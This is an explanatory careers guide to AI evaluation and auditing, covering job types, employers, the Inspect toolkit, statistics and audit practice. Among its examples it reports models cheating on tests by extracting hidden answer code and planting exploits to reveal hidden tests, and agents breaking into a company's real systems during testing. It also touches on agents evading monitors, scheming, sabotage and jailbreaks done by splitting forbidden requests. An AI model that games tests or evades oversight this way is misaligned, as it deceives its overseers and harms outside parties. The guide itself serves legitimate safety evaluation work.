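# Careers in AI evaluation and auditing: skills, employers, pay, and overlap with alignment research

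## What AI evaluators and auditors do

AI evaluators run structured tests of what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. AI auditors independently check what developers say about their systems, safeguards and conduct. Both occupations developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which are built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators and auditors work inside those companies, in nonprofits and consulting firms, and in government institutes. They find out whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether the company behind it has the protections it describes.

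Evaluators and auditors differ in what they examine day to day and in what counts as finished work, but people use the two words loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". The agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

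### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure ability in a field such as hacking or biology, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying. NPR also counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations, a use of the term that overlaps with auditing.

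Red teaming is a deliberate attack on a model's safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes researchers who try to get past them with misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a failed one proves much less, since a more patient attacker may still get through.

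An audit independently checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and ends in a reasoned conclusion. Assurance is the broader work of giving others, such as regulators, customers or a board of directors, well-founded confidence that a claim is true. Evaluations, red teaming and audits all supply evidence for it. The criteria are the weakest part of AI auditing, and Jefferson Public Radio reported that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Candidates for jobs with "auditor" in the title may therefore want to ask what the employer means by the term.

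A hypothetical case shows the difference. A developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software, which helps people who repair programs and people who break into them equally. The developer says it has contained this ability by making the public version refuse such requests, limiting the full version to approved security firms, and keeping the copies that run inside the company off the internet.

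A tester might collect 60 programs with known flaws, give the model the tools a human specialist would have, run it several times on each program, and count the programs in which it finds the flaw. A result of 41 would measure the model's ability, but not how well its safeguards work. A red teamer takes the public version and tries to get it to comply with a forbidden request, perhaps by splitting the request into ten innocent-looking ones.

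The auditor first splits the developer's statement into parts that are each either true or false. She asks for the list of accounts with full access and compares it with the list of approved firms. She reads the network settings for the internal copies, samples the logs, and asks the engineers whether anyone has ever opened a connection. If one research team has been running copies with internet access since the spring, the statement is false, regardless of how the model scored on the 60 programs.

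### Four kinds of job

The best-known job is building and running tests. The test builder decides which ability or behaviour matters, writes tasks that bring it out, runs the model on them and works out what the score means. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that there are more sources of variation at each step from a single model to a larger system to several agents working together (an agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, rather than only answering as a chatbot does). Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Developers still use the results. Patricia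 Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which they test, fix and test again before deciding on a release.

Reviewing a company's evidence and practices is closer to what an accountant or an inspector does. Much of the work concerns risk reports, which are a developer's written assessments of the dangers its models pose. When METR, an American evaluation nonprofit, reviewed a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025, Anthropic supplied nonpublic evidence in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Reviewers also have to track exactly which version of a report they assessed. For the later report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote one review of the text dated 11 February and a second of the text it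 received on 3 March, and promised an update if the public version changed in any way that affected its opinions.

Evaluators and auditors sometimes review another team's tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal evaluations for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend). Judging these evaluations requires knowing how to build good ones. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommend that audits examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology.

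Standard-setters write the rules that testers and reviewers follow. The field has few rules so far, so a small group of people has considerable influence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and includes questions about how the test was conducted and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. According to NPR, one provision is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Other standard-setters work on developers' own policies. METR advises companies on their frontier safety policies, which commit a company to stronger safeguards once its models reach a given level of ability.

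The remaining job is running the infrastructure. Testing an agent requires a sealed computing environment, software that launches many runs at once, and a record of every step the agent took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a widely known toolkit for this called Inspect. On 18 June 2026, it began releasing more of the software behind its evaluations. Hawk, METR's platform for running agent tests at scale, builds on Inspect. Engineers in these jobs may never design a test, but they need to keep the environment sealed because a leak can turn a test into a real attack.

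METR does all four kinds of work, so the categories are more useful for classifying tasks than for classifying employers. A person in a small organisation may well do two kinds in the same week.

### In-house, third-party and government posts

An evaluator's employer matters as much as the task, because the employer determines what the evaluator can see and who can act on the result.

In-house evaluators work for the developer. Kumari notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of their testing this way. In-house evaluators can test a model while it is still in training and get a weakness fixed before anyone outside the company learns of it. The drawback is that the company is evaluating its own work. In-house work now also covers the safeguards around a model. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents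 in which agents tried to evade or disable them.

Third-party evaluators belong to organisations separate from the developer and bring a different perspective and often a speciality, as SecureBio does in biology. Most of their work on unreleased models depends on the developer giving them access, but some evaluations are done without the developer's involvement, including three that METR lists from 2025 of models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside the developer, with access to internal systems, records or staff. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic reasons that someone on the inside can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees directly.

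Government evaluators do much of the same technical work with public authority, though usually less than outsiders assume. The UK institute tests models before and after release. It is not a regulator, as the British technology trade association techUK (2024) pointed out, and it does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The developer still decides whether to release a model.

### Alignment research

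Alignment research is technical research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding good performance in training, not by writing it line by line, so a model rewarded for satisfying a grader may learn to do so at the user's expense. An alignment researcher might change the training to prevent this, or search the model's internal workings for signs of it. An evaluator measures whether it happens and how often. Many people do both kinds of work. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, has stress-tested OpenAI's methods of training models to stop scheming, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions while appearing to comply. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also cites joint work with OpenAI in which models came to favour the grader's preferences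 over users' instructions as training went on.

### How the occupation formed

The first dated entry in METR's list of its work is a March 2023 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team was then called ARC Evals and was a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. One of its main concerns was autonomous replication, meaning whether a model could copy itself to other servers and obtain more computing power without help. Later in 2023 the project became a standalone nonprofit and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR says its early work inspired several leading companies to build their own evaluation teams. The companies did build such teams afterwards, but the claim that METR inspired them is its own and comes from a page meant to attract applicants.

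In November 2023 Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government described in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* as the first body of its kind in the world. The government made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent to run it. The institute's three functions were evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information between governments, companies and academics. The United States set up a counterpart that month, and other countries followed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

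Neither METR nor the institute called itself an auditor, but outsiders began to treat METR as one. METR's Beth Barnes published a correction in about the spring of 2024, judging from the listing in Bloom's *METR (org)*, an index page on a forum for alignment researchers. She wrote that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard GPT-4 or Claude as having passed a METR audit. The early exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations, covered by a confidentiality agreement. METR had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release decision. METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, because OpenAI had given it only early versions of GPT-4, which it could not train further, and never the final version. METR's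 priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped to produce methods that governments, companies or other outsiders could use.

That correction also fairly describes what a real audit would require, and some of it has since happened. Every entry in METR's list before October 2025 is a test of a model. From that month the list also includes reviews of companies' methods and risk reports, and in March 2026 METR red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal agents.

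### The events of July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. Other admissions followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website, which is mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face agents' behaviour on 26 August.

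The incident strengthened the case for examining companies as well as models. Outside testers had often received only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

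On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the same pledge by OpenAI's Sam Altman to that day. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

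Placements began that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team had six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered these arrangements much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

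## Building and running evaluations: the technical skills

Evaluators of frontier models mostly follow the same steps, whoever employs them. They describe a threat, write tasks, build a sealed environment, draw out the model's full ability, time human experts, run the model, read the record of what it did, analyse the results and write them up. Hardly anyone does all nine. Employers hire for a few steps at a time, and their job titles overlap heavily, so candidates have to work out from the listed duties which steps a job covers.

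AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, are a good example because the institute published results for two versions of the model. One test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-stage attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. A human would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

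### Describing the threat and designing the tasks

A threat model is a written account of who might do harm with an AI system, how they would do it, and where the model would help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes simulated networks where the attacker already has access and nobody is defending, which test whether a model can do the rest alone. Building a good threat model requires knowing how real attacks happen, and the tools are mostly documents and conversations with specialists. The typical mistake is to test something that was never the obstacle. If most people can't grow a dangerous virus because they lack laboratory technique, a quiz on published facts about viruses measures very little of the risk.

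AISI looks for this skill in its biologists. For its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* post, which closed to applicants on 6 September 2026, it sought someone who could turn ambiguous questions about biological risk into experimentally testable claims and tell theoretical from practical danger. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a notice from July 2026, also lists threat modelling among the team's tasks.

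Evaluators next turn the threat into tasks. AISI uses two kinds of hacking task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which makes scoring automatic. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to chain dozens of actions together. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, but those tasks test skills one at a time.

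Designers have to check that a competent person could solve the task, and that no one could solve it without the skill being tested. They often discover later that they were wrong. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228 in January, it removed 15 old tasks and updated another 53, which together made up 40% of the original set.

A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. AISI built a range called "Cooling Tower" around operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The model never reached the industrial systems, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking them.

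AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* role, advertised in May 2026, is mostly task design. The engineer spends 60% of the time designing and developing tests, 30% on infrastructure and 10% on research and communication. For a similar post in April, AISI required applicants to be able to contribute to tasks, environments, tooling and scoring. Evaluators keep needing harder tasks because models master the existing ones. Mythos Preview, for example, completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite (its set of short, self-contained hacking tasks) on every attempt.

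### Building an isolated environment, and what Inspect does

Engineers usually build the sealed environment from containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Docker creates containers and Kubernetes manages large numbers of them. Tools such as Terraform and Pulumi let engineers describe the whole set-up in code, so that a colleague can rebuild it exactly. The typical error is leaving the model a way to reach the internet or the answers. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found it extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to a task.

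This step calls for more conventional engineering experience than the others. In March, METR (2026) advertised for a cloud infrastructure engineer with at least eight years of professional experience to look after systems that run many thousands of containers at once. Familiarity with AI safety was desirable but not required.

Inspect, AISI's open-source toolkit, gives evaluators a standard way to write and run tests in Python. Each test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the problems and usually the correct answers. The solver is the procedure the model uses to attempt each problem, and can be a single prompt or an agent with tools. The scorer checks whether the attempt succeeded. In the earlier example of 60 flawed programs, the dataset would have 60 entries, the solver would be an agent with a code editor and a debugger, and the scorer would compare each reported flaw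 with the real one.

Inspect then handles the parts common to every test. It sends requests to the model, opens a sandbox (a sealed environment) for each attempt, repeats attempts, stops them at a set limit and saves a full log that the evaluator can browse. The evaluator can rerun the test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name.

Someone who learns Inspect can use it at several employers. Apollo Research had recently switched to Inspect as its main framework when it posted *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), and METR runs it with its own additions. Apollo lists Inspect experience as a bonus, so a good Python programmer can learn it on the job. AISI also hires people to work on the toolkit itself. The duties in its undated posting *Software Engineer* include adding features to the sandboxes and fixing faults that appear in Inspect during a live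 test because a model developer has changed its API.

### Eliciting the model's full ability

Elicitation means prompting a model, giving it tools or training it so that a test shows its full ability. A model only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the test machines, returns the output and prompts it for the next command. AISI's engineers add tools that a human attacker would use, such as software for capturing network traffic or taking compiled programs apart. They also limit how many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, the model can use.

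The token budget can change an evaluation's result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. To follow trends over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it could not calculate a trend.

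The typical error is to attribute a low score to the model when a weak set-up caused it. Refusals cause the same confusion, because a model that declines a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold.

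Apollo's autumn 2025 job posting required comprehensive experience in steering language models, such as through prompting, building agents and scaffolds, and further training. This skill most clearly separates evaluation engineers from other good programmers. People can practise it at home, since prompting and scaffolding need only paid access to a model.

### Timing human experts

A score means more when readers know how hard the tasks are for people. AISI rates each task in its narrow suite by how long it would take a cybersecurity expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Its 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

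Collecting a human baseline means running a small study. The evaluator has to recruit people with the right background, give them the same instructions and tools as the model, and decide how to count those who give up. If the average includes only people who finish, it understates how long a hard task takes. The only tools needed are a copy of the test environment, a timer and some way to record the session. The typical error is to treat a rough guess as a measurement. METR corrected its human time estimates for 26 tasks in the January revision.

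METR has long treated this as research work. In an old job advert, from when its technical team had about 12 people, METR made researchers responsible for validating tests by analysing how human baseliners performed. Experience with human participants is also useful for AISI's *Research Engineer* role on the Societal Impacts team, applications for which closed on 21 June 2026. One sample project is a study in which several people and several AI participants converse and play a game.

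### Running the model and reading the transcripts

Most of the thinking is done by the time testing starts. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) describes a testing campaign roughly every two weeks, with thousands of runs across hundreds of environments. Developers often leave little time for testing. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release and cut the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days.

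Evaluators need both speed and good record-keeping. They have to record which version of the model they tested, with what budget, and how many times. The typical error is an unfair comparison. AISI's chart for The Last Ones averages ten runs of Mythos Preview at every budget up to 100 million tokens. For Claude Opus 4.5, it averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. AISI marks the change on the chart, but a reader who missed it would put too much trust in the Opus 4.5 results above 10 million tokens.

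METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role, advertised in August 2026, requires strong software engineering skills, "speed and scrappiness", and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts.

A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Two attempts with the same score can have very different transcripts. A failure may reflect the model's ability or just a server crash, and a model may succeed by solving the task or by finding the answer key. The transcript may also show the model reasoning about whether it is being tested. Evaluators most often go wrong by trusting the score without reading the transcript, but some also build a theory on one striking passage.

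Engineers at Apollo Research go through transcripts quickly with the help of language models, pick out the most interesting evidence, run follow-up experiments on it, and then send it to the developer and answer questions. Apollo's autumn 2025 research post required people who can think of alternative explanations for a finding and test them. By June 2026, its *Research Scientist/Engineer* post similarly called for people who can get a signal from large, messy datasets and notice anomalies.

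### The time horizon and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on reading transcripts. METR reports software ability as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's method, which it published in early 2025, assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

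P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The evaluator runs the model on all the tasks and finds the values of h and β that best fit its successes and failures.

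If the fit gives h = 4 hours and β = 0.7, the model should succeed on about a third of 8-hour tasks, two-thirds of 2-hour tasks and 80% of 1-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the stricter measure that AISI uses in its hacking trends, would be about one hour. Since t is always the human's time, a 4-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

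METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate for the same model on the same tasks therefore varied more than twentyfold depending on how evaluators interpreted the transcripts.

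When a model takes a shortcut, none of the three ways to score the attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a bug. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so reclassifying a handful of attempts can move the fitted curve a long way.

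METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable judgement, but METR's own test did not settle the question, and part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. METR also thinks that its prompts and the exact wording of its task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which makes cheating partly a task-design problem. It was already preparing a successor, Time Horizon 2.0, which in August it expected to be running within 6 to 18 months.

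### What ten runs can establish

AISI's results for The Last Ones raise a different statistical problem, which is small sample size. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (a version saved further along in the model's development) completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to conclude that the model had become twice as good.

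A model's success rate over ten attempts is only a rough guide to its underlying rate, the share it would complete over thousands. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The method behind it produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For small numbers of attempts, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, for example, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that success is impossible.

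For the earlier version, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The interval's centre is 0.356 and its margin is 0.248, so the true rate plausibly lies between 11% and 60%. For the later version, the centre is 0.572 and the margin is 0.260, giving a range of 31% to 83%. Both versions could have a true rate of 45%, in which case there was no improvement.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the two results directly. Fisher's exact test does this by calculating how often chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly. If the two versions did not differ, 9 successes in 20 attempts would split 6 to 3 or wider about 37% of the time. Researchers usually require a figure below 5% before they claim a difference. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success rate from 30% to 60%. At 100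 million tokens per attempt, that is about 4.2 billion tokens per version.

The later version may well be better. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This is further evidence but not proof, because if the earlier version also had ten attempts, a gap of 3 to 0 would arise by chance about one time in five. Evaluators can learn more without adding runs by counting the stages a model completes instead of recording only pass or fail. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 stages on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

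More attempts at one network would also show only how the model does on that network. For its narrow suite, AISI estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times. Resampling the tasks matters because ten attempts at one task are much weaker evidence about hacking in general than one attempt at each of ten tasks. The typical mistake is to count every run as a separate piece of evidence. A spreadsheet can do the Wilson calculation, and Python's statistical libraries can do the resampling.

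### Writing up

A good write-up states exactly what the test showed. In AISI's example of a full interpretation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given AISI's set-up, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in its suite. Each of these conditions matters, and the typical error is to leave them out. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its staff wrote that they could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

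Evaluators usually use plotting software and increasingly follow a reporting standard. METR's *Careers* page names two standards that METR has contributed to, STREAM and AEF-1. Evaluators should also disclose the terms of their work. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens by stating that OpenAI had to review and approve the text.

Apollo requires people who can explain findings briefly to technical and non-technical readers. METR's staff write for system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), regulators and social media, although METR lists strong writing as a nice-to-have for its Evaluation Execution post. AISI made clear communication an essential criterion for the Research Engineer post it advertised in April 2026.

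### What employers require and what they welcome

| Post | Required | Welcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Evaluation Execution, August 2026 | Strong software engineering, speed, attention to detail | Research judgement, writing, project management |
| Apollo Research, Research Scientist/Engineer, June 2026 | Python engineering, data analysis, efficient workflows, clear writing, wide experience of using AI models | Inspect |
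| AISI, Research Engineer, April 2026 | Software engineering, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, experiments at scale | AI safety research, open-source work or publications |
| AISI, Cybersecurity Engineer, May 2026 | Python, experience in one area of offensive security | Virtualisation tools, communicating research |
| AISI, Virologist, September 2026 | Doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, biosecurity risk assessment | Laboratory or clinical virology, coding |
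| AISI, Research Engineer, Societal Impacts, June 2026 | Python, data or machine-learning engineering or web development, enough machine learning to follow recent papers | Specialism in a field such as cognitive science or criminology |

Software engineering matters most in nearly all of these jobs, and where employers name a language, it is Python. Some employers explicitly require experience with language-model agents, as Apollo did in 2025. Others only imply it in the duties they list, as at METR, where staff connect new models to METR's scaffolds. Sound experimental design matters most in jobs with "research" in the title. METR said in March 2026 that it was hiring mainly for a stream that relies much more on execution and engineering than on research science.

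A doctorate probably matters less than many applicants assume. Of these posts, only the virologist's mentions one, and AISI accepts equivalent practical experience instead. Apollo requires no formal background and welcomes self-taught candidates. The table lists publications only once, as an alternative to open-source work. In an old advert, METR sought a strong publication record in machine learning or several years of hard engineering or research, but it has since merged its researcher posts into a single opening.

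Some of these lists are stricter than others. METR and Apollo both encourage people who miss some of the criteria to apply. For its Cybersecurity Engineer post, AISI likewise expected successful candidates to meet many of the criteria but not necessarily all. For its Research Engineer post, however, AISI screened applications against the essential criteria, so a lack of experience with a machine-learning framework would seriously weaken an application.

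### Where other expertise can replace machine-learning depth

Biologists have the clearest route into evaluation work without a machine-learning background. AISI told applicants for the virologist post that they did not need to be machine-learning researchers but did need to know enough about frontier AI to discuss test design seriously with people who are. The virologist mainly judges whether a model's answer is scientifically meaningful or merely sounds plausible. A model can produce a confidently worded laboratory protocol containing one fatal mistake that an engineer scoring it would probably miss. Coding is only a bonus because the virologist works alongside engineers.

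Cybersecurity evaluators can substitute subject knowledge for machine-learning expertise, but they still need to program. AISI gives the example of a penetration tester (someone whom organisations pay to break into their systems) with at least a year of experience, strong Python, and some practice in designing challenges or ranges. Someone who builds exercises for a security training company would also fit, and already does much of the job. When the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an offensive security researcher in 2026, it described deep machine-learning expertise as "welcome but not required".

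METR requires more of the people who investigate incidents. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* role, advertised in August 2026, is for someone who has investigated severe security incidents from beginning to end. The investigator must also understand how developers train and deploy frontier models, because the job includes explaining both how an agent got in and why it acted as it did.

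Psychology is a weaker substitute. AISI's Societal Impacts team uses methods from cognitive and behavioural science, and it needs people who can run a sound study with human participants. But its engineering post requires maintainable Python and a working knowledge of machine learning, and a specialism in cognitive science is only a bonus. A psychologist who already analyses data in Python would be a strong candidate. One who has only used point-and-click statistics software would need to learn to program first, or look for a research post where someone else builds the experiment.

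## Examining a company: audit skills and working relationships

Testing a model leaves most of a developer's safety claims unchecked. A company may say that only 40 employees can use an unreleased model, that training never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, or that a named executive can halt a release. To confirm such claims, an outsider has to read the company's records and talk to its staff.

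*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would get more work if audits became routine. Much of the paper is a proposal, and practice in 2026 still fell short of it.

### What an audit covers and how far to trust it

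Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. People may misuse a system, the system may behave in ways nobody intended, someone may steal the model or its users' data, and wide use may cause social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor looks at the whole organisation, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if the company guards it badly or runs it internally without supervision. They call judging the whole from one part an abstraction error. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) used a narrower definition, describing third-party assessments as evaluations conducted on frontier models.

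The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4, based on how much confidence readers can have in the findings. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and her findings mostly cover one system. At the higher levels, she takes less for granted and examines more of the organisation. The paper describes AAL-1 as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal it sets for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A good auditor could therefore still be fooled by a determined liar inside the company, and she should say so in her report.

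An audit requires expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few people have all four, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia. Reviewers of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divided the work similarly. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A candidate needs to know one field well and enough about the others to recognise when to consult a colleague. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialities.

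### Agreeing scope and access

The auditor and the company first agree on what she will examine and what she will be able to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it, and little time. The agreement needs to cover each of these separately, since unlimited use of a model is of little use if it lasts four days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

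The hypothetical auditor from earlier is checking a developer's statement that internal copies of its hacking model stay off the internet. She needs to know which versions the statement covers, from what date, and whether "internal" includes contractors and rented servers. She also needs to settle who may talk to her, who will see the draft, how long the company has to comment, and what to do if she finds something alarming outside the agreed scope.

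Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of only validating measurements the company has picked. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that AI software summarise records too sensitive to share.

Negotiating these terms takes firmness and a working knowledge of AI development. An auditor who doesn't know that training runs produce intermediate checkpoints won't ask for them. She should also allow extra time. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

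### Turning safety claims into checkable statements

Companies usually write their safety claims in ordinary prose, so a claim can be true in one sense and false in another. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

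METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) breaks that conclusion into parts. Anthropic had named nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It had also made three general claims that counted against all nine: that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions.

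METR objected that the second claim did not specify how complex a task had to be. Anyone defending such a claim can dismiss a counterexample by calling the task simple. METR suggested stating the length of task on which the model would be unable to cover its tracks, which would give a tester something to measure. It also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

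An auditor can treat any claim this way by asking what record would prove it false. In the hypothetical case, "we keep internal copies off the internet" becomes "between 1 March and 31 August, no server running the model had an open outbound connection". If she can't think of such a record, she should send the claim back for rewriting.

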